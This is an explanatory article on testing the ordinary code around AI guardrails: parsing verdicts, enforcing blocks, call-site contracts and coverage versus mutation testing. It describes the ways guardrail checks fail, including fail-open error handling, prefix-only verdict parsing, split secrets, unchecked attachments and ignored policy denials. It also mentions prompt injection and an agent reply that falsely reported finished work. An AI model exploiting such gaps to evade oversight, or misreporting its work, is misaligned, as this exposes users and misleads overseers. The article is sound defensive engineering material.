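# Testing the code around AI guardrails with property-based and metamorphic methods

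## What is the code around a guardrail model, and why test it apart from the model?

A guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt. It can block, change or allow the content. Companies use guardrails, for example, to turn away requests for weapons instructions or to keep passwords and personal data out of a chatbot's replies. The part of a guardrail that judges content is the detector, which may be another language model, a smaller classifier or a plain text pattern. Its answer, such as "safe" or "unsafe", is the verdict. The rest of the guardrail is the plumbing, the ordinary code that carries content to the detector, reads the verdict and acts on it.

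Language models and most detectors are hard to test because nobody can predict their exact answers. The code around them is easier to test because it does the same thing every time it gets the same request and the same verdict, so a developer can write down what it should do and check that it does. Two methods suit this kind of code. Property-based testing checks a stated rule against many randomly generated inputs, and metamorphic testing checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way. To use either, the tester has to know which code is under test, and the simplest way to find out is to follow a single request through the system.

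### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types a question into an online shop's chatbot. Products differ in the details, but NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, which documents the company's NeMo Guardrails library, and AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, which documents a guardrail service from Amazon's cloud business, describe much the same path. In small steps it runs like this:

1. Build the input (deterministic). The code picks out the text that the detector will judge and puts it into the form the detector expects. For Llama Guard 4, a detector model from Meta, that means filling in a template with a list of forbidden categories and the conversation so far. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets different rules for the two directions. When the detector judges a user's message, the template must leave out the chatbot's answer to it; when the detector judges an answer,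 the template must contain both.
2. Call the detector (stochastic, unless the detector is a plain pattern). The code sends the prepared input off, often over a network, and waits.
3. Parse the verdict (deterministic). Llama Guard 4 replies in generated text. The first line reads "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists category codes such as "S1,S2". Some piece of code has to turn this into a yes or a no. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, a documentation page for a library that wraps the previous version of the same detector, gives its rule: the content is invalid if the generated text contains "unsafe" in upper or lower case, and valid otherwise.
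4. Call the main model (stochastic). If the input passes, the code sends the customer's question to the model that writes the answer. If the input fails, the AWS service returns a preset message and discards whatever the model has produced.
5. Check the output (mixed). The answer goes through the first three steps again, usually with settings of its own.
6. Act (deterministic). The code lets the answer through, edits it or blocks it. Where several detectors disagree, it needs a rule for choosing. The guardrail system in *MAS-Guard* (2026) takes the strictest decision on offer: blocking outranks asking the user for confirmation, which outranks sending feedback to the AI agent, which outranks allowing.
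7. Log (deterministic). The code records what happened and why. In a worked example from Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a language model classifies a promotional message as safe, a fixed rule then finds an email address in it and changes the result to "block", and the record keeps the model's original reasoning next to the override.

"Stochastic" is a slightly loose word for steps 2 and 4. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so one prompt can lead to different replies, but a classifier need not use randomness. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, in a single pass and without generating text. It still poses the same problem for a tester as a language model, because no one can tell from the code what score a new text will get.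 Results can also change when the customer's code hasn't. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails periodically and automatically, and recommends that customers keep testing.

In both steps 2 and 4, the program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, call such a place in a program an LLM call site. They argue that because the model's behaviour varies from run to run and its input can steer it, any guarantee has to come from the program around the call.

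### Recognising bad content and stopping it

A guardrail can fail at detection, when the detector does not recognise harmful content, or at enforcement, when the detector recognises the content but the program lets it through anyway.

In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) reproduced a clear case of the second kind in NeMo Guardrails. The detector, a regular expression (a formal text pattern), matched a string in the test text and returned a positive result. The framework still allowed the output, because no code translated that result into a decision to block. A later version added that code, and the same text was blocked. A better pattern would have made no difference, since the existing one had worked. Liao's tests therefore check separately, on every run, whether the detector found the planted text and whether the intended action followed.

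Guardrails are sometimes deliberately set up to detect harmful content without acting on it. Amazon's service has a "detect mode" for trying out settings, in which the guardrail only reports what it finds. The sample record in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows violent content with "detected" set to true and "action" set to "NONE". AWS's *Concepts* documents a related interface whose checks never block, mask or rewrite anything. They return scores, and the customer's own code decides what to do with them. The detector in *PGuard* (2026) likewise flags content whose probability of harm passes a threshold, and leaves it to the application whether to report the flag, interrupt the reply or steer it elsewhere. Even a guardrail designed to block has separate steps for judging and acting. *FreoStream* (2026) describes one that follows a reply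 as the model writes it and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a judgement, safe or unsafe, and an action, continue or block. In the paper's definition, "block" follows automatically from "unsafe", but in a running system this happens only if the code is written correctly.

Most published testing concerns detection. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, voluntary guidelines issued in January by the Singapore government agency IMDA (2026), names two common methods. One is benchmarking, which scores a system on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The other is red teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for inputs that get past the defences. In a typical benchmark study, *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 detector models prompts, answers and written-out reasoning from language models and compared the detectors'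 labels with reference labels. They read a high rate of missed items as a sign that a detector "fails to reliably block unsafe content", but the experiment did not involve any blocking. A wrong label can reasonably be taken to mean that users would be exposed, but correct labels protect users only if the code around the detector acts on every label it receives.

Let *d* be the share of harmful items that the detector recognises, and *e* the share of recognised items that the program then stops. Leaving aside the main model's own refusals, the guardrail stops *d* × *e* of the harmful items. Ovalle and colleagues built their detector for reviewing logged conversations, and it catches 93.2% of harmful responses when it may wrongly flag at most 5% of safe ones. If a live guardrail used a detector that good but the surrounding code lost one positive verdict in ten, it would stop about 84% of harmful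 responses. This figure assumes that the losses are random, but faults in the code usually affect a particular kind of request every time, and an attacker who finds that kind of request can keep using it. For that attacker *e* is zero, so the guardrail stops none of these requests, however good the detector is.

Red teaming does test the code around the guardrail model when testers attack the whole application, which IMDA calls output testing. But this tests the model and the code together, which makes the result hard to interpret. As Weng and colleagues point out, end-to-end evaluations show whether an attack succeeds but not which check was missing. A tester who can only type messages into a chat window also has few ways to make the detector time out or return a garbled verdict, and so may never learn what the program does in those cases. IMDA presents its safety tests as a complement to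 the usual testing of software components, both individually and in combination.

### What a test of the plumbing consists of

Every test needs a way to decide whether the result is right, which software researchers call a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues define it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviours from its incorrect ones. They also allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is easy to write because the output must equal the input times itself. In an automated test, the oracle is often an assertion, a line of code that makes the test fail if the actual result differs from the expected one.

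*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) applies standard kinds of software test to programs built on language models. A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself, such as the rule that the strictest decision wins. Two detectors with four possible decisions each give sixteen combinations, and a unit test can quickly run through them all and check that each produces the right decision. An integration test checks whether several pieces work together, for example whether a verdict that the parser has read correctly also reaches the code that blocks. The NeMo fault was in a connection between pieces, and the detector would have passed its own unit tests.

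An integration test of a guardrail needs either the model or a test double, which is a stand-in for a real component. In *Test Doubles*, a chapter on testing practice at Google, Trenk and Bly give the example of a payment program whose tests use a fake credit card service to avoid charging a real card on every run. A double for a detector can be a single line of code that always returns "unsafe". Trenk and Bly prefer the real component when it is fast, deterministic and has simple dependencies, but a large language model meets none of these conditions. Kohl and colleagues add that cloud providers charge for real models by the token, while a double is free and responds immediately.

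With the double in place, tests can use exact assertions. If the detector returns "unsafe", the user must receive the refusal, and the main model's answer must not appear. This must hold on every run, so a single failure proves a fault in the code.

The same kind of assertion works badly on the detector itself. At the 5% limit, the detector of Ovalle and colleagues catches 78.6% of harmful requests, the best result among the models they compared. Suppose a developer picks twenty harmful requests at random and asserts that the detector must flag each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that all twenty assertions pass is 0.786 to the twentieth power, or about 0.8%. The test suite would almost certainly fail even though the detector was performing as measured. A developer can sensibly require a minimum detection rate over a large sample, which benchmarks measure. Both kinds of test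 are necessary, because even flawless code around the detector cannot stop harmful requests that the detector misses.

### A small guardrail in code

The following function is a guardrail in miniature. It is in pseudocode, a simplified notation that reads like a programming language.

```
function answer(request, classify, model):
    try:
        verdict = classify(request.text)
    on error:
        verdict = "safe"
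    if verdict starts with "unsafe":
        send REFUSAL
        return
    for each chunk of model(request.text, request.attachments):
        send remove_secrets(chunk)
```

The function sends the request text to a classifier, which answers in the style of Llama Guard. If the classifier raises an error, the function sets the verdict to "safe". If the verdict starts with "unsafe", the function sends the user a refusal and ends. Otherwise it calls the main model and streams the reply, passing it on in small chunks while the model is still writing. Before sending each chunk, it calls `remove_secrets`, which removes text that matches patterns typical of passwords and access keys.

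A request may also carry attachments, such as images or documents, which go to the main model while the classifier receives only the text. Real interfaces often have this restriction. The checks in AWS's interface currently accept only text, and Mozilla.ai's wrapper also takes only text.

Only `classify` and `model` are stochastic. The function receives both as arguments, so a test can pass in doubles and run the other lines unchanged. Those lines are all plumbing, except for the pattern matching inside `remove_secrets`. The function has four faults, which later tests will expose.

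## What goes wrong in this code?

Faults like those in the small guardrail above also occur in widely used software. The most detailed evidence comes from a study that Weng and colleagues published in October 2026, covering 496 LLM call sites in 40 open-source agentic systems. In an agentic system, a language model helps decide what happens next and can act through tools, for instance by running commands or clicking links. The sample totals 13.4 million lines of code and includes coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, browser agents, research assistants and trading programs.

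Most of these call sites are not guardrails. But at 50 of them, across 17 systems, the program uses a label or score from the model to decide which operations run, as a guardrail does with a verdict. The rest also prepare an input, read a reply and act on it, so they can go wrong in much the same ways.

### A contract for each model call

Weng and colleagues take the idea of a contract from older work on proving programs correct. For example, a square root function may require a non-negative number and guarantee a result whose square is that number. Once someone has verified the function, its callers can rely on the guarantee without checking each result. A language model comes with no such guarantee, so the program around it has to check its results.

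The contract of a call site therefore has three parts:

- Before the call, it limits when the program may call the model and with what input. A trading program, for example, must know which stock it is asking about. A guardrail must hand over all the content that needs judging.
- In the request, it covers the instructions, the required format of the answer and settings such as how much randomness the model may use.
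- After the reply, it limits which replies the program may accept. If the model picks a tool, the tool must be one that the program offered. If it returns a verdict, the verdict must be one of the allowed answers.

A program can enforce the same rule more or less strictly. To stop an agent from deleting files, the developer can write the rule into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, which Weng and colleagues call "prompt-only". The program can instead inspect every command and refuse deletions, which makes the rule "code-checked". Or the developer can give the model no tool that deletes files, which makes the rule "capability-bound". A prompt-only rule fails whenever the model makes a mistake or someone persuades it to disobey. A code-checked rule fails only if the check has a bug, and a capability-bound rule can't be broken.

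### Looking for checks that do not exist

Missing checks are harder to find than existing ones because nothing in the code marks their absence, and a reader who starts from the code tends to accept its omissions as normal. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a list of what each call site should check, written by someone who had not seen what it did check.

They divided the work among four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and controlled what each could see. One agent read the code and described the purpose of the call, leaving out how the code achieved it. For a topic filter, the agent might write that only suitable topics may proceed, without mentioning the prompt or the parser. Every statement had to remain true even if a developer replaced the current format, checks and fallbacks.

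A second agent, which saw only this description, worked out how the call could fail and proposed constraints to prevent each failure. A constraint entered the expected contract if the agent could give a concrete failure that would occur without it, the constraint did not forbid any legitimate behaviour, and the other constraints did not already imply it. This produced 2,699 expected constraints. A third agent, which saw the code but not the expected contract, listed 5,017 constraints that the programs actually impose. The last agent compared the two lists and counted an expected constraint as satisfied only if the program enforced it at the right stage, with the required force, and on every path through the code.

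The result depends heavily on the work of language models, and the expected contract is a reconstruction that no developer of these systems approved. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might accept slightly different constraints. Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgements in total, and those who reviewed the expected contracts did not see the code either.

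The reviewers agreed closely by one measure, Gwet's AC1, which ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, a more familiar measure, was sometimes much lower. On whether a description was free of implementation details, AC1 was 0.92 but kappa was only 0.33. Kappa can fall sharply when nearly all items get the same label, as they did here, but the low value also suggests that the reviewers often disagreed about which few descriptions were bad. This probably matters little for the main result, because the share of unmet constraints changed by less than one percentage point when Weng and colleagues left out the 48 descriptions that reviewers had flagged.

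### Many checks, few complete contracts

Of the 492 call sites, 82% have checks in code both before and after the model call, but only 26 (5.3%) satisfy their whole expected contract. Overall, 63% of the expected constraints are unmet.

"Unmet" includes constraints that a program enforces in part, which account for 39 of the 63 percentage points. In another 15% of cases the constraint is missing altogether, in 5% the program allows what the constraint forbids, and in 4% the check comes too late or is too weak. The 63% is more informative than the 5.3%, which mostly follows from it. The median contract has four constraints for each task that a call site performs, and a program that met each with a probability of 37%, independently of the others, would meet all four only about 2% of the time.

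Of the constraints that programs impose after the model replies, 97% are in code. But 72% of the constraints they should impose at this stage are unmet, the worst rate of the three stages. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extract or clean up the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors and retries, but only 114 that check a value against a permitted list or range. Developers will write the first two kinds just to keep the program running, but they have to decide separately to check whether a well-formed reply is acceptable.

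At the request stage, 67% of constraints are prompt-only, meaning the program relies on the model to follow them. Some have to be, because code can't verify that a model has reasoned carefully. But across all stages, 268 prompt-only constraints concern form, such as the maximum length of a list, and a few lines of code could check them.

There is little sign in the data that developers take more care where a reply decides what the program does next. At such call sites, 61% of the expected constraints are unmet, compared with 66% elsewhere.

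### Verdicts misread, checks bypassed, denials ignored

Weng and colleagues sorted the 1,697 unmet constraints, which they call gaps, by cause and found that ten recurring patterns cover 99% of them. Several of their examples could easily occur in guardrail code.

STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code then approves the topic unless the reply begins with "No", so it also approves the topic when the model replies "no" in lower case or refuses to answer. A test that tried only the two expected replies would pass. The documented rule for the Llama Guard wrapper described earlier has a similar weakness, because it treats content as valid whenever the reply lacks the word "unsafe", even if the reply is empty. It is safer to accept only the exact reply that means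 "allowed" and to treat everything else as a problem.

Other programs have a correct check that covers only some of the routes through the code. SWE-agent, which repairs software, is supposed to carry out one action per reply. It enforces this when the model answers with a structured function call, but not when the reply goes through one of its other parsers. Developers of gpt-researcher, a research assistant, had fixed a security bug by cleaning model replies before displaying them on a web page, but they added the cleaning step to two of the components that display replies and missed a third. Weng and colleagues found 101 gaps of this kind in 28 of the 40 systems. In a guardrail, the unchecked route might be a streamed answer or an attached file.

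The browser agent Skyvern has a policy engine that decides whether the agent may click a link. In the researchers' test, the engine denied the click on every run, but the code that performs the clicks never reads the decision. The lost detector result in NeMo Guardrails was the same kind of fault. Liao confirmed 18 cases, across 11 groups of framework projects, in which safety evidence did not properly reach the place where it was needed.

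A program can also accept an answer that was not among the options it gave the model. JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, asks the model to choose from a list of candidate tools. In all five test runs, none of which involved an attacker, the model named a tool that was in the full catalogue but not on the list, and the program accepted it. The remaining patterns include 146 cases in which the program uses a default or passes a failure on as a normal result when it should reject the reply.

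### How many of the gaps matter

A missing check does harm only if a bad value can get through and some later code acts on it. Weng and colleagues checked all 1,697 gaps by hand against these two conditions and ruled out most of them. In 303 cases, another check downstream or a working validator stopped the bad value. In 84, the faulty code was dead or needed an unusual configuration, and in 137 the value never reached security-relevant code. The largest group, 716 gaps, arose before the model had replied and did not change what the program did with the reply.

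That left 290 gaps, or 17%, that were technically exploitable, meaning that a real entry point leads to the defect, an attacker or a model error can supply the bad value, and the code that receives it acts without checking further. Even in these cases, enforcing the missing constraint would not always prevent harm. For example, a program may fail to check both that a reply is non-empty and that the tool it names is permitted, and only the check on the tool would stop an attack. The researchers therefore assessed whether enforcing the constraint missing at each exploitable gap would break or at least narrow the path to harm, which they call the threat chain. They found that it would for 114 gaps, or 7% of the total.

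The patterns differ a good deal in how often this happens:

| Stage | Pattern | Gaps | On the threat chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Inputs not checked | 330 | 3 |
| Before the call | Model has more power than the task needs | 90 | 10 |
| In the request | Task not fully stated | 242 | 8 |
| In the request | Input altered, or outside text not marked off | 93 | 12 |
| After the reply | Format only partly checked | 249 | 11 |
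| After the reply | Content not checked | 253 | 20 |
| After the reply | Default used in place of a rejection | 146 | 1 |
| After the reply | Action accepted that was not on offer | 138 | 23 |
| After the reply | Rule stated in the prompt but never checked | 43 | 2 |
| Any | Check present on some paths only | 101 | 23 |
| Any | Other | 12 | 1 |

Accepting actions that were not offered and checking only some paths together account for 14% of all gaps but 40% of the gaps on the threat chain. Unchecked inputs are the most common pattern overall but almost never appear on the threat chain.

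The 114 gaps stem from 60 separate mechanisms, since one faulty piece of code can leave several constraints unmet. On a standard severity scale, 9 of the 60 rated as critical and 21 as high. Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of the mechanisms, 36 of them with a real model producing the bad value. Of the other 22, 15 didn't trigger because the model or the service hosting it declined to produce the value. This is weak protection, because the next model may produce it and the code would still be faulty. All these trials used one substitute model, so they show that a fault can trigger but give little indication of how often it would in normal use.

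For each of the 38, the researchers then wrote the smallest patch that enforced the missing constraint. The patches ran from 1 to 366 lines. All of them stopped the original exploit, and 23 closed the hole completely. Many of the other 15 cases needed either a judgement about meaning that hard-coded rules cannot make or a stronger barrier around the code that the model writes.

The low figure of 7% is reassuring for agents, but it may not carry over to guardrails. The screening discarded most faults that arise before the reply because they do not affect how the reply is handled. In a guardrail, such a fault can be enough to let harmful content through. If the code leaves out half of a document, the detector may return a valid "safe" for the half it received, and everything after that works as designed. The low rank of unchecked inputs in this study is therefore not a good reason to test them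 last in a guardrail. The 40 systems are also all open source, and commercial guardrails may be better or worse.

### Faults that users report, and faults they don't

Weng and colleagues looked for missing checks, including ones nobody had noticed. Earlier research mostly started from problems people had reported. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. They collected over 3,000 issue reports, confirmed 320 as defects, and then searched all the applications for more examples. They found 546 defects in total, in 18 patterns, and 77% of the applications had more than three types of defect.

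They studied integration failures, in which each component meets its own specification but the combination fails. They counted only failures that developers could ease by changing how the components interact, without retraining the model or patching a library. In 85% of the applications, the program could send the model more text than the model could accept, and 83% did not properly validate the input's format. In 26%, the model's output could arrive in a format the rest of the program did not expect. The applications date from May 2024, and current models accept much longer inputs, so the 85% is probably out of date. The format problems do not depend on the model's input limit and may well have lasted longer.

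A later and larger study, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), sampled 385 faults from 13,602 issues and proposed code changes in 40 repositories. It found that faults regularly spread from one component to another, so a fault may show up far from its cause. In *LIDL*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) describe a crash whose error message pointed to the call to the model provider. The mistake was in the code that prepared the request, which added a field for tool results even when there were none.

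Wrong behaviour can be harder to notice than a crash. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier count of 1,026 defects, of which 31.8% caused crashes and 30.7% caused wrong behaviour. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a case in which the model's reply read like a record of completed work, although the work had never happened. Neither the surrounding program nor the user received any sign of trouble. A guardrail that fails to block looks much the same to the user, who simply gets an answer. Studies based on user reports are therefore likely to undercount such failures. One example is *When Agents Fail* (2026), which drew on 951 posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, along with other sources.

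Searching source code directly avoids this bias. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) used an automated tool to look for nine known integration defects in 692 projects. However, such a tool finds only the patterns in its catalogue and cannot determine what a particular guardrail was supposed to enforce.

### A rule that skipped two folders

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a failure of this sort in early 2026. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps labelled material away from the assistant. For some weeks, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these policies.

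In a service advisory quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let items in those two folders be "picked up by Copilot even though confidential labels are set in place". Emails in other folders did not appear to be affected. John (2026) also reports in the *Fortune* article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Microsoft acknowledged a code error.

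The email was already labelled and the rule was already in place, so enforcing it required no detector model, and the fault lay entirely in deterministic code. The check seems to have covered only some paths, though Microsoft's public statement does not identify the faulty code. The fault occurred before the model call, a stage that the screening by Weng and colleagues mostly set aside.

The harm seems to have been limited. In a statement printed in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft said that users had written the affected emails themselves and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The company conceded that Copilot should still have excluded the emails.

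According to the alerts seen by The Stack, Microsoft identified the problem and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging it on February 3. It later dated the start of the issue to January 21, and it was still monitoring the rollout on February 19. Office365ITPros says that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, which makes that folder an easy case to test. A basic test would put one labelled message in each folder and assert that none reaches the model.

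## What do developers test now, and why does line coverage mislead?

Most tests that developers write for AI software already exercise deterministic code. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 frameworks for building AI agents and 439 applications built with them. They read a random sample of 759 and noted which part of the system each one tests. Four groups of components account for 65% of the sampled tests in frameworks and 75.6% in applications: tools and parsers, workflows, logs and outputs, and a group of limits that includes guardrails, timeouts and access controls. The part that contains the language model gets about 5% of the tests, and prompts get about 1%. In older machine-learning software, 24–30% of the testing effort goes to the model.

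Hasan and colleagues think developers concentrate on the parts they can control and inspect. They also found that these projects do not use metamorphic testing, and suggest the reason is that relations between open-ended answers are hard to define. That difficulty is much smaller for the code around a guardrail, because a developer can work out the correct action for any verdict.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for different kinds of test in 157 open-source agent projects. They found conventional tests in 87.3% of them and security or safety tests in 60.5%. Only eight (5.1%) had tests for adversarial attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or document to override the model's instructions.

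Some of the security tests are good examples of how to test the code around guardrails. The browser agent browser-use tests that it blocks forbidden websites, even when the web address contains login details, and that it removes password fields from its snapshots of web pages. In the percentages, however, a project with one such test counts the same as a project with hundreds. Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the 157 projects give the agent several routes to similar powers, and a check on one route may not cover the others.

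There is less evidence on testing by hand. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by university students who had worked in 21 teams to build applications around a language model. Most often, the students tried prompts with a goal in mind and looked at the replies. Fewer wrote unit tests for parsers and other backend code, and fewer still automated their integration tests. The faults they reported included replies that the program failed to parse and valid replies that it misinterpreted.

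Students are a poor guide to professional practice, but any tester who only reads the replies in a chat window will miss some model outputs. In the study of LLM call sites described above, Weng and colleagues found that 48% of model outputs influence what the program does next or get executed, and that 73% of these never reach a person.

### How much of the code the tests reach

Most tests target the plumbing, but they may still miss much of it. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) traced which code in ten widely used agents depends on the model's output. This includes the code that parses replies, carries out the actions the model chooses and decides whether to allow them. On average, the existing tests run only 44% of the lines in this code.

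The researchers also examined 700 decision points in this code. The tests tried every outcome at about a quarter of them and missed half entirely. Policy guards, which decide whether an action may go ahead, were tested most thoroughly, with every outcome tried at 15 of 30. For code that recovers from errors, the figure was 9 of 51. This gap in testing error recovery is worrying because guardrails need to do the right thing even when the detector fails.

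To check whether the tests would detect a fault, Xiong and colleagues made mutants, copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each. On average, 33.6% of mutants made at least one test fail, a share called the mutation score. About 38% of the mutants had their fault in code that no test ran. For another 26%, the tests ran the faulty code and still passed. The tests therefore missed more than two in five of the faults they reached.

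### Lines, branches and conditions

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Some tools report statement coverage, which is nearly the same. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur during the tests. An `if` has two outcomes, so full branch coverage requires its condition to be true at least once and false at least once.

Condition coverage requires each part of a decision to be true in some test and false in another. Suppose a guardrail blocks a request if the user is unverified or the harm score is above 0.8. Two tests with a verified user, one with a high score and one with a low score, cover both branches. Condition coverage also requires a test with an unverified user, which could reveal a mistake in the code that recognises one.

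A stricter version, modified condition/decision coverage, requires the tests to show that each part can change the outcome by itself. Safety standards such as DO-178B, for aircraft software, require this coverage (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*).

All these measures describe which code ran and which way its decisions went. They contain no information about whether a test checked the result.

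### Three tests that miss four faults

The small guardrail function shown earlier has four faults:

- The prefix fault: the function blocks a request only if the verdict starts with "unsafe". If the classifier answers "Unsafe", puts a blank line first or returns an empty reply, the request goes through. The topic filter in STORM had the same weakness.
- The exception fault: if the classifier raises an error, for example because it has timed out, the function treats the request as safe.
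- The chunk fault: `remove_secrets` sees one chunk of the reply at a time. If the key "SECRET-12345" arrives as "SECRET-" followed by "12345", neither chunk matches the pattern, and the user receives the whole key.
- The attachment fault: the main model receives the attachments but the classifier does not, so nothing checks a harmful instruction in an attached document.

Suppose a developer writes three tests for this function. The helper `run` calls `answer` with the given text and test doubles, then joins everything `answer` sends into a single reply.

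```
test "refuses an unsafe request":
    reply = run(text = "a harmful request",
                classify = always returns "unsafe",
                model = sends ["some answer"])
    assert reply equals REFUSAL

test "removes a secret":
    reply = run(text = "hello",
                classify = always returns "safe",
                model = sends ["The key is SECRET-12345."])
    assert reply does not contain "SECRET-12345"

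test "handles a classifier error":
    reply = run(text = "hello",
                classify = always raises an error,
                model = sends ["some answer"])
    assert reply is a string
```

This looks like a reasonable suite, with a test for each of the function's main jobs and one for an error. The first test runs the lines that send the refusal and end the function. The second runs the loop that cleans and sends the reply, and the third runs the error handler. Together, the three tests run every line of `answer`.

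The three tests also cover every branch. The `if` is true in the first test and false in the other two, the call to the classifier both succeeds and fails, and the loop both runs and finishes. Condition coverage is complete as well, because the only `if` has a single condition. All three tests pass without detecting any of the four faults.

The tests miss the exception fault because running a line does not check its result. The third test runs the line that turns an error into "safe", but checks only that some text came back. It would pass whether the function sent a refusal or the model's full answer. Coverage would stay at 100% even if the developer deleted every assertion in the suite.

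The tests miss the prefix and chunk faults because a line can work for one input and fail for another. They try two verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe", which is enough to cover both branches of the `if`, but a classifier that generates text could return almost anything. The secret in the second test has 12 characters and arrives in one piece. There are 11 places to cut it in two and 2,047 ways to cut it into two or more pieces. The tests try none of these splits, yet the line that calls `remove_secrets` counts as covered after one chunk.

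Line coverage doesn't reveal the attachment fault because the code that should pass the attachments to a classifier is missing, and a coverage report cannot mark an absent line as untested. Deleting a safety check can even improve the figure: if the tests run eight of a function's ten lines, and the other two are the check, deleting it raises coverage from 80% to 100%. Weng and colleagues compared call sites with their expected contracts and found that absent or incomplete checks are common in practice.

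Among stricter measures, mutation testing can reveal weak assertions, and condition-level criteria require testers to try more inputs when a decision has several parts. Neither would reveal the missing check on attachments.

### Does higher coverage mean that tests find more faults?

Researchers have argued for decades about whether coverage predicts how well a test suite finds faults. The best-known sceptical result is in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). Inozemtseva and Holmes built test suites of various sizes by randomly selecting tests from large Java projects, then compared each suite's coverage with its ability to catch mutants. Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with the ability to catch mutants, but only a low to moderate one among suites with the same number of tests.

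A larger test suite tends to run more lines and catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if higher coverage does not make the suite better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but "should not be used as a quality target". A 2021 summary of the study for programmers, It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, took it to mean that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

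Others objected to the comparison. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015) pointed out that the same study had found a strong relationship before it controlled for size. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) argued that developers seldom choose between several suites for one program; they have one suite and want to know how good it is. It found that, across a large set of open-source projects, statement coverage was a better predictor of the share of mutants caught than branch or path coverage.

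This objection seems right for the question most developers have. Across the ten agents in the study by Xiong and colleagues, line coverage of the code that depends on the model ranges from 5% to 93%, and its correlation with mutation score, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.97. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since tests cannot catch a fault in code they never run. For the same reason, very low coverage is a reliable sign of poor testing.

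High coverage is harder to interpret. The best-tested of the ten agents, Kimi Code, has 93% line coverage of this code, but its tests still miss 29% of the mutants. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) examined suites that nearly all had line coverage close to 100%. Their mutation scores varied, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.11. When almost every suite is near the maximum, coverage is of little use for comparing them.

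High coverage still has some value. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study by Chekam and colleagues, which found that fault detection rises significantly only once coverage is high. It also cites a study of 100 open-source Java projects, in which Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs that appeared after release. However, popular projects may have both more tests and more users to report bugs, which could hide a benefit of coverage.

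A coverage report is useful for finding guardrail code that no test runs, such as the refusal or the error handler. Each gap gives the developer something definite to fix. Once tests run every line, the report can't show any more gaps, and the developer has to look at the assertions and inputs instead.

### Tests that AI agents write

Coding agents now write a good share of new tests in some projects. Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, studied 2,232 commits (saved sets of changes) to the tests of ten projects and found that AI wrote 16.4% of the commits that added tests. They chose the projects with the most AI test activity in their dataset, so the share was probably lower elsewhere at the time. The median AI test had two assertions and the median human test had one, but AI and human tests raised coverage by similar amounts. The researchers left open whether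 the extra assertions catch more faults.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) has newer results that include fault detection:

| Author of the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Vacuous tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 90.5% | 75.2% | 13.8% |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 64.7% | 13.7% |
| Codex | 75.5% | 54.6% | 7.9% |
| Human | 73.0% | 56.6% | 13.6% |

On average, the agents outperformed the human developers on both coverage and mutation score. But Codex's tests covered slightly more lines than the human tests and caught slightly fewer mutants, so ranking by coverage would put the two in the wrong order. Vacuous tests, which seem to be those that still pass when a stub replaces the real code, were about as common among human tests as among Claude's and Cursor's. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) also found that Claude's tests were no weaker than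 human ones.

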